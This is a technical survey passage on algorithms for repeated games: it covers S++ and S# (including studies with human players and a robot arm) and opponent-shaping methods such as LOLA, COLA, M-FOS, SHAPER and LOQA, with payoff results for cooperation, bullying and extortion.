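S++ builds its experts from the game's payoffs before the first round. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with 13 experts, ten of which come from five possible compromises between the players. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might pay 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and when only one player defects, 5 to the defector and 0 to the other. If both always cooperate, each earns 3 per round. If they take turns defecting, each averages 2.5. If one always cooperates while the other defects every second round, the first averages 1.5 and the second 4.

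S++ selects the most equal compromise, the best one for each player that leaves the other at least its security value, and two more that add variety. It turns each compromise into two experts. The first plays the agent's part of the compromise. The second also punishes an opponent that deviates, until the opponent has lost more than it gained by deviating. The punishing expert is a bully when the compromise favours the agent, and the expert that never punishes gives in to bullying when it favours the opponent. The other three experts include the maximin strategy and a learner that works out a best response to the opponent's past behaviour.

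Each expert has a potential, which is the most that S++ expects it could earn per round. S++ also keeps an aspiration level $\alpha$, the payoff per round that it currently aims for, which starts at the highest potential of any expert. It then repeats these steps:

1. It sets aside every expert whose potential is below the aspiration level.
2. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for $m$ rounds.
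3. It works out its average payoff $R$ over those rounds and moves the aspiration level towards it:

$$\alpha(t+m) = \lambda^m \alpha(t) + (1-\lambda^m)R$$

4. It updates the experts and their potentials.

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration level changes. The choice in step 2 follows an older rule called S, under which the agent tends to keep an expert that meets its aspiration and replace one that falls short. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* found that copies using this rule reach efficient outcomes if the game and their starting aspirations meet certain conditions.

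Crandall's version of Chicken, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, shows what the aspiration level does:

| Chicken | Swerve | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.33, 1 |
| **Stay** | 1, 0.33 | 0, 0 |

An agent with an aspiration of 1 considers only experts that could earn 1, which are the ones that bully the other driver. If the other driver also stays on course, they crash and earn 0. With $\lambda$ at 0.99, as in Crandall's 2014 tests, 18 crashes in a row lower the aspiration level to 0.83, and the agent starts to consider the deal in which both swerve. The agent takes much longer to accept 0.33 from a driver who never swerves, because its aspiration level needs at least 110 rounds to fall that far.

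S++ also has a maximin fallback, but it is slow to react. The 2014 version switches to maximin once its total payoff is more than 100 below what the security value would have earned it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma on the same scale, the security value is 0.2, so an agent that kept cooperating with a constant defector would lose for 500 rounds before the fallback took effect.

Crandall tested the first half of this design, setting aside experts with low potential, by adding it to four existing expert algorithms. Adding it to S produced S++. Each algorithm played 12 opponents in ten games. All four improved, and after 1,000 rounds their average disappointment was below 0.05. According to Crandall, the original algorithms tried so many experts early on that their behaviour looked incoherent, and a learning opponent could not work out how to respond. With fewer experts to try, the agent becomes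 predictable enough for the two sides to reach an agreement.

### Against 24 other algorithms

Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms in two-player games with two actions each. If each player strictly ranks the four possible outcomes, there are 144 different games of this kind. Each pairing played games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures at each length:

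- average payoff over all games and opponents
- the share of opponents against which the algorithm earned more than any other did
- the lowest relative score
- how common the algorithm became over 10,000 generations in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread
- results in two kinds of elimination tournament.

S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. Selected results show how unusual this consistency was. The last two columns give the ranks at 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

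| Algorithm | Mean of 18 ranks | Rank by average payoff | Rank by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 3, 2, 3 | 5, 2, 4 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 |
| S++ with simple experts | 6.1 | 5, 4, 4 | 4, 6, 10 |
| Q-learning | 14.4 | 17, 17, 7 | 17, 18, 7 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 15.3 | 11, 14, 22 | 11, 16, 23 |
| Exp3 (a no-regret algorithm) | 17.2 | 19, 23, 11 | 16, 23, 6 |
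| Random play | 24.4 | 24, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25 |

Generous tit-for-tat did well in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly elsewhere, and it fell behind in longer games because it doesn't adapt. Exp3 chose from the same full set of experts as S++ and still finished near the bottom, while S++ with simpler experts did fairly well. So the rule for choosing experts seems to have mattered more than the experts.

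Ranks can make small differences look large. Crandall's 2014 paper mentions an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms on randomly generated games, in which the best and worst average payoffs differed by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking also depends on which algorithms are compared, and this one included S and a simplified S++.

In the game of Chicken, S++ behaves differently against different opponents. Against a copy of itself, it starts by bullying, which fails, and then switches to the fair, cooperative experts. Against Bully, which never gives way, it learns to swerve. Against MBRL-2, a reinforcement learner that adapts to its opponent, S++ keeps bullying until MBRL-2 accepts the smaller payoff. Plain S doesn't achieve this consistently because it doesn't set aside the less ambitious experts, so it doesn't keep bullying for long enough to teach MBRL-2 to give in.

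S++ recovers from the crashes that its own bullying causes in self-play, but like MetaStrategy, it rewards opponents that bully it. The comparison scores each algorithm only on its own payoff, so it also favors exploitation, and S++ earns some of its high payoffs by bullying learners.

### Playing with people

Crandall and colleagues next paired S++ with people in four games of at least 50 rounds. They defined mutual cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over their security values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is both players cooperating. Copies of S++ cooperated well with each other, but S++ and a person achieved mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

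The researchers suspected that the players needed to talk, so they built S#, which adds messages to S++. Before each round, both players can send phrases from a fixed list. Because each expert follows a simple plan, S# can state the plan in words, threaten to punish the other player for departing from it, and say when it has forgiven them. When the other player makes a proposal, such as that both cooperate, S# considers only the experts that fit the proposal and meet its aspiration level. If there are none, it chooses as S++ would. S# pays less attention to players who don't follow their own proposals, and it stops talking to those who keep ignoring its proposals.

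Three studies of S# involved 220 people and 472 games. In the last, 66 participants played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game through a computer that hid their partner's identity. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) lists payoffs for the Alternator Game, a three-action game in which the players do best by taking turns earning 100 and 40, an average of 70 each.

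Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# often reached mutual cooperation. Messages doubled the rate for both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# cooperated as often without messages as people did with them, and more often when they could send messages. In this study, the correlation between a player's payoff and the rate of mutual cooperation was 0.91.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap between machine pairs and human pairs to two habits of the human players. After both sides had cooperated for two rounds in a row, S# usually kept cooperating, but many people defected, and nearly all of them earned less as a result. Many people also broke promises, while S# generally did what it had announced. The researchers estimated that human pairs would have done almost as well as pairs of S# without these two habits, assuming nothing else about their play changed.

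S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and people sent more praise. Even so, participants rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence and clarity, and were about as likely to think it was human. The experiment made things easier for S# because people could send only phrases that it could process and didn't know when they were playing a machine. Earlier research has found that people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine.

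The wording of the messages also matters. Oudah and colleagues had 96 people play four games against either S# or a more lenient expert algorithm. The agent either followed Dale Carnegie's advice to praise people and avoid criticizing them, boasted and insulted them, stated only facts, or sent no messages. The researchers measured how well each agent got people to cooperate and whether people wanted to play with it again. The most successful agent combined a strategy that quickly became effective with polite messages that explained what it was doing.

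### The Block Dilemma

If S# needs messages to cooperate with people but not with its own copies, its play must differ from people's in some way. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) looked for the difference in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, using a game called the Block Dilemma. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A set is valid if its blocks all have the same colour, all have the same shape, or have nothing in common. A player with a valid set earns the sum of the numbers on its blocks, in cents, and a player with an invalid set loses a quarter of that sum.

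The squares make the most valuable set. The preprint of *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the game in which a player who gets all the squares earns 40 points and the other earns 10. If the players take turns getting the squares, each averages 25 points a round, which the researchers call efficient cooperation. In aloof cooperation, both players take middling sets in every round, which earned them 18 points each in the earlier version. They earn fewer points this way, but neither has to give up the squares first and trust the other to do the same in the next round.

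Pairs of people played 15 rounds for real money. Participants in the ten pairs that could talk freely earned an average of $1.08 per round, and many of these pairs took turns with the squares. Participants in the ten pairs that couldn't communicate averaged $0.67. Most of these pairs settled into aloof cooperation, and none reached efficient cooperation.

Copies of S# behaved differently. They often learned to take turns even without messages, and they hardly ever chose aloof cooperation. One player kept all the squares more often than in human pairs, particularly when the copies couldn't communicate. These were the most typical outcomes in the whole set of studies:

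| | Two people | Two copies of S# | A person and S# |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With communication** | Efficient cooperation | Efficient cooperation | Efficient cooperation |
| **Without communication** | Aloof cooperation | Efficient cooperation | Fighting |

The results for mixed pairs come mainly from a study in which 45 people played against Tibor, a talking robot arm running S#. When Tibor gave no signals, the pairs cooperated in about 25% of rounds, and 3 of 12 participants took turns with it for at least two rounds in a row. In every other condition, the cooperation rate was more than twice as high. When Tibor stated its plans, people earned $0.76 per round instead of $0.46, and Tibor earned $1.04 instead of $0.76.

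S# bargained hard even when it could communicate. Tibor proposed keeping all the squares for itself in 12 of the 22 games in which it could state its plans, while the human player made the same demand in only four. Over all conditions, Tibor earned $0.90 per round and the people earned $0.61, an imbalance that the rate of cooperation alone would not show.

To check whether people simply disliked playing with a robot, Whiting and colleagues had ten more participants play silently against a person who was secretly following S#'s instructions. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. These participants earned about half as much as people in the silent human pairs, and their games involved significantly more fighting. They also cooperated less, but this difference was only marginally significant, so the small test can't rule out some dislike of robots. It does suggest that S#'s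 strategy was the main problem.

The likely cause is S#'s high starting aspiration level, which works well against other algorithms. Aloof cooperation yields too little to meet that level, so S# rules it out and tries to take turns or get all the squares. S# then seems hostile to a person who offers aloof cooperation. It would consider aloof cooperation once its aspiration level had dropped, but 15 rounds leave little time for that. With $\lambda$ at 0.99, the starting level would still have 86% of the weight after the last round.

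Whiting and colleagues suggest two remedies. A machine could predict what people will do and adapt, although it might then settle for aloof cooperation when a better deal was available. It could also keep proposing the better deal but make it feel less risky to the other player.

### Known payoffs, hand-built experts and small games

S++ needs both players' payoffs to find the compromises and to work out how to punish. This is a strong assumption for a negotiation, where people often hide what they want. Crandall's 2014 paper relaxed it a little with tournaments in which players misjudged each other's payoffs by random amounts, but the 2018 experiments still relied on everyone knowing the payoffs exactly.

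The experts also limit what S++ can do. Crandall proved that, under certain conditions, S++ either earns at least its best expert's potential or eventually keeps that expert permanently among its options. One condition is that S++ never underestimates an expert. Another is that it compares potentials with the lowest aspiration level so far, whereas the tested version used the current one. Even if the conditions hold, the result does not cover strategies outside its set of experts. For instance, S++ considers only deals that repeat every one or two rounds, so it would never offer one in which a player gets the larger share two times out of three.

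*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) extended the approach to games with several moves in each round by reducing their many possible strategies to a handful of experts. S++ can then learn which expert to follow much as it does in Chicken. But to find the compromises, it has to solve a model of the whole game, including how each move changes the situation. This is practical for a game with nine blocks, but in many environments an agent sees only images or text and has no such model. Crandall and colleagues also left for future work games with more than two players, hidden information or payoffs that change between rounds.

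## LOLA and the methods that shape how an opponent learns

S++ relies on ready-made strategies to influence its opponent. An agent that learns by following gradients can discover such strategies itself if it accounts for how its own behaviour changes what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first method to do it explicitly.

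### Why naive learners defect

Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as did most later papers on shaping:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

Each agent has a memory-one strategy and learns by adjusting its five probabilities. A payoff one round later counts for 0.96 as much.

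With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent cooperates in return often enough. Suppose the opponent reacts only to the player's last move, and cooperating raises the probability that the opponent cooperates in the next round by $d$. The player then loses 1 now and gains $2 \times 0.96 \times d$ on average a round later, so cooperating is worthwhile only if $d$ is above 0.52. For tit-for-tat, $d$ is 1. For a learner that starts with random probabilities, $d$ is zero on average and seldom above 0.52, so the other player usually learns to defect.

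A naive learner also has no incentive to become more responsive. Rewarding an opponent for cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 each time and brings no benefit if the opponent's strategy is fixed. The benefit comes from teaching the opponent to cooperate more, and the naive learner's gradient leaves that out. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up averaging -1.98 per round, which corresponds to almost constant mutual defection.

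### The LOLA update

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two strategies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the players' expected payoffs. A naive learner with step size $\delta$ makes the update

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\nabla_1$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta_1$. LOLA instead tries to increase its payoff after the opponent's next learning step, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. It predicts that step by treating the opponent as a naive learner with step size $\eta$:

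$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The predicted step depends on $\theta_1$, because the agent's strategy affects which changes would benefit the opponent. If the step is small, a straight-line approximation gives

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_2 V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\theta_1$, including the part that runs through $\Delta\theta_2$, gives the LOLA update:

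$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2.$$

The last term does the shaping. $\nabla_2 V_1$ describes which changes in the opponent's strategy would help the agent, and $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$ describes how the agent can make those changes more attractive to the opponent. (The original version ignores the fact that $\nabla_2 V_1$ also depends on $\theta_1$. Several later versions include this.)

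As a simplified case, suppose that the opponent cooperates half the time and the agent's choices don't yet depend on what the opponent does. The agent could become more likely to cooperate after the opponent has cooperated. With payoffs averaged per round, the ordinary gradient for this change is -0.48, because the extra cooperation lowers the agent's own payoff. But the change also raises the opponent's gradient towards cooperating by 1.92, and the agent gains 2 per unit increase in the opponent's cooperation. The shaping term is therefore $3.84\eta$, which outweighs the loss if $\eta$ is above 0.125.

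So LOLA learns to reciprocate only if the step size it assumes for the opponent is large enough. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this assumed step size the look-ahead rate and reports the same pattern. All the methods it compared ended in mutual defection when the rate was 0.03, whereas LOLA learned tit-for-tat when the rate was 1.

### LOLA's original results

In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents averaged -1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the average fell slightly to -1.17.

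LOLA also did better than a naive learner when they played each other, earning -1.28 to the learner's -1.54. Two naive learners got -1.99 in this test, so a naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, and would do better still by switching to LOLA. The researchers then tried a second-order version, which predicts that its opponent will make a LOLA update. It earned -1.17 against ordinary LOLA, less than the -1.04 that ordinary LOLA earns against a copy of itself. They took this as encouraging evidence that LOLA is hard to exploit, but noted that an opponent using a broader search might still exploit it.

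The Coin Game is a harder test because cooperating takes several moves. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can reach, each averages zero. Naive learners did this, while LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time.

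These agents could read the exact parameters of each other's neural networks. When they had to estimate the parameters from observed behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins at random. LOLA's cooperation in this game therefore depended heavily on information that real opponents rarely provide.

### Extortion

Some strategies earn more than tit-for-tat against a naive learner. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a memory-one player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can impose a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. They called such strategies zero-determinant strategies. Among these, extortion strategies give the player a larger share of the gains over mutual defection than its opponent gets.

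For example, suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 0.8 after the opponent cooperates and never cooperates after the opponent defects. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction $c$ of rounds, the extorter cooperates in $0.8c$ of them. The long-run averages are then

$$\text{extorter: } -2 + 2c - 0.8c = -2 + 1.2c, \qquad \text{opponent: } -2 + 1.6c - c = -2 + 0.6c.$$

The extorter always gains twice as much as the opponent. An opponent that always defects gets -2. One that always cooperates gets -1.4, and the extorter then gets -0.8. The opponent's best response is to cooperate every time, even though it would get -1 from a fair partner.

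A naive learner changes its strategy to raise its own payoff, which here means cooperating more. The extorter can gain more by lowering the probability from 0.8 towards 0.5. The opponent still gains slightly from cooperating as long as the probability stays above 0.5, and the extorter's payoff approaches -0.5. No strategy can do better against an opponent that plays a best response, because the opponent can always get -2 by defecting. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes extortion as the Stackelberg strategy of the repeated game.

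Extortion fails against a copy. If both players use the strategy above, each cooperates only 0.8 times as often as the other did in the previous round. Even if both start by cooperating, each cooperates only about 11% of the time after ten rounds, and they end up defecting forever. An opponent that realizes that the extorter can change strategy may also refuse to cooperate until it gets a better deal.

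### What a shaper can earn from a no-regret learner

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives more general results for opponents that use no-regret algorithms. A player that commits to its Stackelberg strategy for the one-round game can earn at least the Stackelberg payoff on average in the long run, because any no-regret learner eventually plays a best response.

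Whether a player can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff depends on the learner. Some algorithms have no swap regret, meaning that they could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played it. Against these, a player can earn no more than the Stackelberg payoff, apart from a sum that becomes negligible in a long game. Some ordinary no-regret algorithms, including Exp3, favour the actions with the best total payoff so far, so they react slowly when the opponent changes its behaviour. In certain games, a player can exploit this by changing strategy over time and earn substantially more than the Stackelberg payoff. Brown and colleagues calculate an upper limit for each game on what a player can earn against a no-regret algorithm, and show that at least one such algorithm allows a player to reach it.

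But a stronger regret guarantee does not make an algorithm the best choice. In almost every game without a pure equilibrium, if both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, at least one would do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. That player must first know the strategy, and if it doesn't know the other player's payoffs, finding the strategy by playing can take exponentially many rounds in the size of the game.

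These results concern learners that choose actions for a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a learner ends up defecting, so an extorter gains nothing. Extortion works on learners that adjust a whole strategy for the repeated game, as the naive learners in the LOLA experiments do.

### Arrogance in self-play

LOLA computes its updates as if its opponent were a naive learner that will adapt to it. When two copies of LOLA play each other, this assumption is false for both. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) called the resulting behaviour arrogant and invented the Tandem game to demonstrate it.

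Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions, and choose how hard to pedal, $x$ and $y$. Negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. Each rider wants to minimize a loss:

$$L_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

The shared term penalizes the riders for working against each other, but each also finds it easier to pedal forwards. When $x + y = 1$, neither rider can gain by changing alone, and their losses add up to zero.

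LOLA does not stay at these equilibria. If the first rider pedals harder by one unit, it predicts that the second will respond by easing off by $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each unit that the second rider eases off would reduce the first rider's loss by 2. Pushing harder therefore seems to bring a gain of $4\alpha$ at no immediate cost. The second rider makes the same calculation, so both push harder and neither eases off. If they settle anywhere, it is where

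$$x + y = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the sum is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9 per rider instead of zero. A smaller learning rate reduces this loss but also slows learning.

Arrogance does much more harm in Chicken. In the COLA paper's version, both drivers get 0 if they swerve and -100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets -1 and the other gets 1. Willi and colleagues found that LOLA in its standard straight-line form crashes in self-play. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports an average payoff of -85.96 for two LOLA copies in the repeated game. Since the two drivers' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, the copies must have crashed in about 86% of rounds. Two naive learners averaged about zero.

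Against a naive learner, the same aggression earned LOLA 0.94, almost the maximum, while the naive learner got -0.97. A developer who tested LOLA only against naive learners would see an excellent result and no crashes. Levi and colleagues attribute the crashes to shaping methods approximating Stackelberg strategies, which are not best responses to each other in Chicken.

### How SOS and COLA respond

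Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, limits the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues start from LookAhead, an older method that predicts the opponent's next step but treats it as something the agent cannot influence. LookAhead leaves the Tandem equilibria alone, but in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it mostly learns to defect. SOS combines the two methods in the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\xi_0 - p\,\alpha\chi),$$

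where $\xi_0$ is LookAhead's direction, $\chi$ is the shaping term and $p$ is between 0 and 1. At $p=0$ this is LookAhead, and at $p=1$ it is LOLA. SOS sets $p$ again at each step using two rules:

- If shaping pulls against LookAhead's direction, $p$ must be small enough that the combined update still points broadly the same way.
- When the players' ordinary gradients become small, which happens near an equilibrium, $p$ shrinks with them.

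Averaged over 300 runs, SOS reduced the loss in the Tandem game to zero, and it learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma about as well as LOLA. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough. The proof doesn't establish where it ends up from a distant starting point, or whether the outcome is good. SOS still models its opponent as a naive learner, and in tests by Willi and colleagues it crashed in Chicken just as LOLA did.

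Consistent LOLA, or COLA, corrects the agents' false beliefs about each other. One could try to do this by having each agent model the other as a LOLA agent, then as an agent that models LOLA agents, and so on. But these predictions may never settle down. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, they grow without limit. COLA instead trains two neural networks to produce updates $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are correct predictions of each other:

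$$f_1 = -\alpha\nabla_1 L_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha\nabla_2 L_2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2).$$

The networks train on randomly sampled pairs of strategies until both equations nearly hold, and then the agents use the networks to learn the game. COLA converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA. At high rates, it learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma and swerved in Chicken. It was the only method in the comparison that reliably found the fair split in an Ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing.

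However, the Chicken result is weak evidence that consistency prevents crashes. Exact LOLA, which computes the payoff after the predicted step without the straight-line approximation, also swerved at high look-ahead rates, even though its agents model each other incorrectly. The approximation may have caused the crashes, since it is least accurate for large steps and the payoff for crashing is so low.

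Willi and colleagues also proved that consistent updates can still be arrogant. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the updates $f_1 = f_2 = -2(x+y+1)$ satisfy both consistency equations. At any equilibrium, where $x+y=1$, they move each rider by -4, so both riders leave the equilibrium even though they predict each other perfectly. Another pair of updates also satisfies the equations, so COLA agents from different training runs might in theory have incompatible expectations, but in practice separate runs found similar solutions.

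### Learning to shape over many episodes

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, learns from experience how to influence an opponent over a long series of steps. It treats the opponent's whole learning process as a larger game, in which one move is the choice of a strategy for an episode of the original game:

1. The agent and the opponent start with random strategies and play an episode.
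2. The opponent updates its strategy with its own learning algorithm.
3. M-FOS looks at what happened and chooses its strategy for the next episode.
4. After many episodes, 100 in the matrix games, M-FOS adjusts its way of choosing strategies to increase its total payoff over all of them. Both players then start again.

M-FOS doesn't need derivatives of the opponent's learning algorithm, because it can observe how the opponent responds. These are some of the average payoffs that Lu and colleagues report, with the first-named player's payoff first:

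| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | -1.98 each | 0.00 each |
| Two LOLA agents | -1.09 each | -85.96 each |
| Two M-FOS agents | -1.01 each | -0.01 each |
| LOLA and a naive learner | -1.30, -1.52 | 0.94, -0.97 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | -0.51, -2.14 | 0.97, -1.03 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | -0.73, -2.09 | -0.94, 0.87 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had always defected. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between extortion and defection faster than the learner could adapt. This switching doesn't work on an opponent that immediately plays a best response, and against such an opponent M-FOS earned -0.71 with a strategy close to pure extortion. According to Lu and colleagues, no earlier learning algorithm had discovered extortion.

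M-FOS also found a way to exploit LOLA, which the second-order test had not revealed, but the result depended on the training method. M-FOS earned the -0.73 in the table when trained with a genetic algorithm. When trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, it earned -1.03, about the same as LOLA. In Chicken, LOLA bullied M-FOS because M-FOS had to start with a random strategy and then gave way. When M-FOS could choose its starting strategy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned -1.5.

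The good self-play scores come from special training, in which an M-FOS agent first practises against naive learners and copies of itself gradually replace them. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS separately for each kind of opponent, so the table doesn't show how one trained agent would fare against all of them.

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) presents a simpler method of this kind. It keeps the agent's strategy fixed while a naive learner adapts to it for 50 steps, then improves the strategy according to its total payoff. One version takes gradients through the learner's entire learning process. Another tries slightly altered strategies and moves towards those that worked well, which requires no access to the learner's workings. The agent matched the best of several familiar strategies in each of 12 matrix games, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it did clearly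 better than any of them.

Balaguer and colleagues also tested the method on people. In each group, four participants contributed money to a common pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and the agent decided how to share it out. The agent's goal was to maximize the participants' total payoff, so it used shaping for their benefit. In a study with 236 groups, it achieved higher payoffs than standard ways of dividing the money. But many participants dropped out, and the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses.

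The Good Shepherd's strategy stays fixed, so it can't exploit a learner in games where any predictable strategy is a weakness. One such game is matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Khan, Willi and colleagues solved this in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) with SHAPER, a single neural network whose memory carries over between episodes, so it can track both what the opponent just did and how the opponent's behaviour has changed through learning. In matching pennies, SHAPER won 0.9 per round from a naive learner, while the Good Shepherd won nothing. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a limited number of rounds, SHAPER earned -0.1 and the learner earned -2.8.

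Khan and colleagues then used a larger grid game in which players collect tokens for cooperation and defection. When two players interact, the tokens they hold determine how likely each is to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. All three shaping methods trained against naive learners, and the researchers then paired them with each other:

| Method | Payoff against a naive learner | Naive learner's payoff | Payoff against a copy |
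|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 | 16.48 |
| M-FOS | 15.49 | 23.88 | 16.25 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 | 0 |
| Naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Here shaping helped both sides, because SHAPER took most of the defection tokens early on and left the learner to practise cooperating. But shapers that did well with naive learners didn't reliably do well with other shapers. Two Good Shepherd agents playing each other earned nothing. SHAPER and M-FOS each did well with a copy of itself, but when paired with each other, SHAPER earned only 7.32 and M-FOS 5.08.

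The same study found that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping. An agent can often tell who has just defected from the positions of the players and coins, so it can retaliate without memory. A skilled agent can also collect every coin before a beginner reaches any, which stops the beginner from learning at all. High scores in this game therefore don't prove that an agent has shaped how its opponent learns.

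### Shaping through values and best responses

Another group of methods avoids both LOLA's derivatives and the long training of M-FOS by using a simpler model of how opponents choose actions. In Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), *LOQA*, the model is that the opponent prefers actions with a higher action value, meaning the total future payoff it expects after taking that action. If $Q_2(s,b)$ is the value of action $b$ in situation $s$, the opponent's probability of choosing it is

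$$\pi_2(b \mid s) \approx \frac{e^{Q_2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{Q_2(s,b')}}.$$

The agent can influence these values. If it defects more often after the opponent defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, and the model predicts that the opponent will defect less. LOQA estimates the values from sampled games and calculates how changes in the agent's strategy would alter them. It then adjusts that strategy to raise the opponent's value for actions that help the agent and lower it for actions that harm the agent.

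Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA against copies of itself and saved earlier versions, which made it less exploitable. In the Coin Game, copies averaged 0.3 per step, when full cooperation would score 0.35. Against a player that always defects, LOQA lost only 0.05. POLA, an improved version of LOLA, achieved a similar result but needed eight hours of training instead of two. Training LOQA for too long can make it less likely to punish defection, because copies that always cooperate rarely see it.

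*Best Response Shaping* (2024) prepares for a more capable opponent. It trains a second network, the detective, to approximate the best response to the agent's current strategy. The detective bases its response on simulated games between the agent and a random player. The agent then adjusts its strategy to make that response more favourable to itself. In the Coin Game, the best response to the finished agents was to always cooperate, and copies also cooperated fully with each other. Neither was true of POLA agents. When always cooperating is the best response to an agent, a selfish opponent has no reason to defect, but it has to be good enough at the game to discover this.

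Advantage Alignment reduces shaping to a small change in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Standard methods make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent, $A^1_t$. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, add a term that includes the opponent's advantage, $A^2_t$:

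$$A^1_t + \beta\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, $\gamma$ gives recent events more weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The agent favours actions that benefit the opponent if things have gone well, and actions that hurt the opponent if they have gone badly and the sum is negative. This form of reciprocity also works when actions are continuous, such as how hard to brake. Duque and colleagues proved that earlier shaping methods do the same thing implicitly. The update needs little enough computation to be used on language models, as in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

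### What each method must know about its opponent

| Method | Information about the opponent | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and SOS | Its payoffs and its strategy's parameters, or an estimate of them | It takes one naive learning step |
| COLA | Its payoffs and its strategy's parameters | It uses the matching COLA update |
| M-FOS | Its current strategy in small games, or a record of its play in larger ones | It learns like the opponents in training |
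| Good Shepherd | Its full learning process, or only the agent's own payoffs while it learns | It learns like the opponents in training |
| SHAPER | A record of its play over many episodes | It learns like the opponents in training |
| LOQA | Its payoffs and an estimate of its action values | It prefers actions with higher values |
| Best Response Shaping | Its payoffs and a simulator of the game | It plays a best response |
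| Advantage Alignment | Its payoffs, to estimate its advantages | It learns from its own payoffs |

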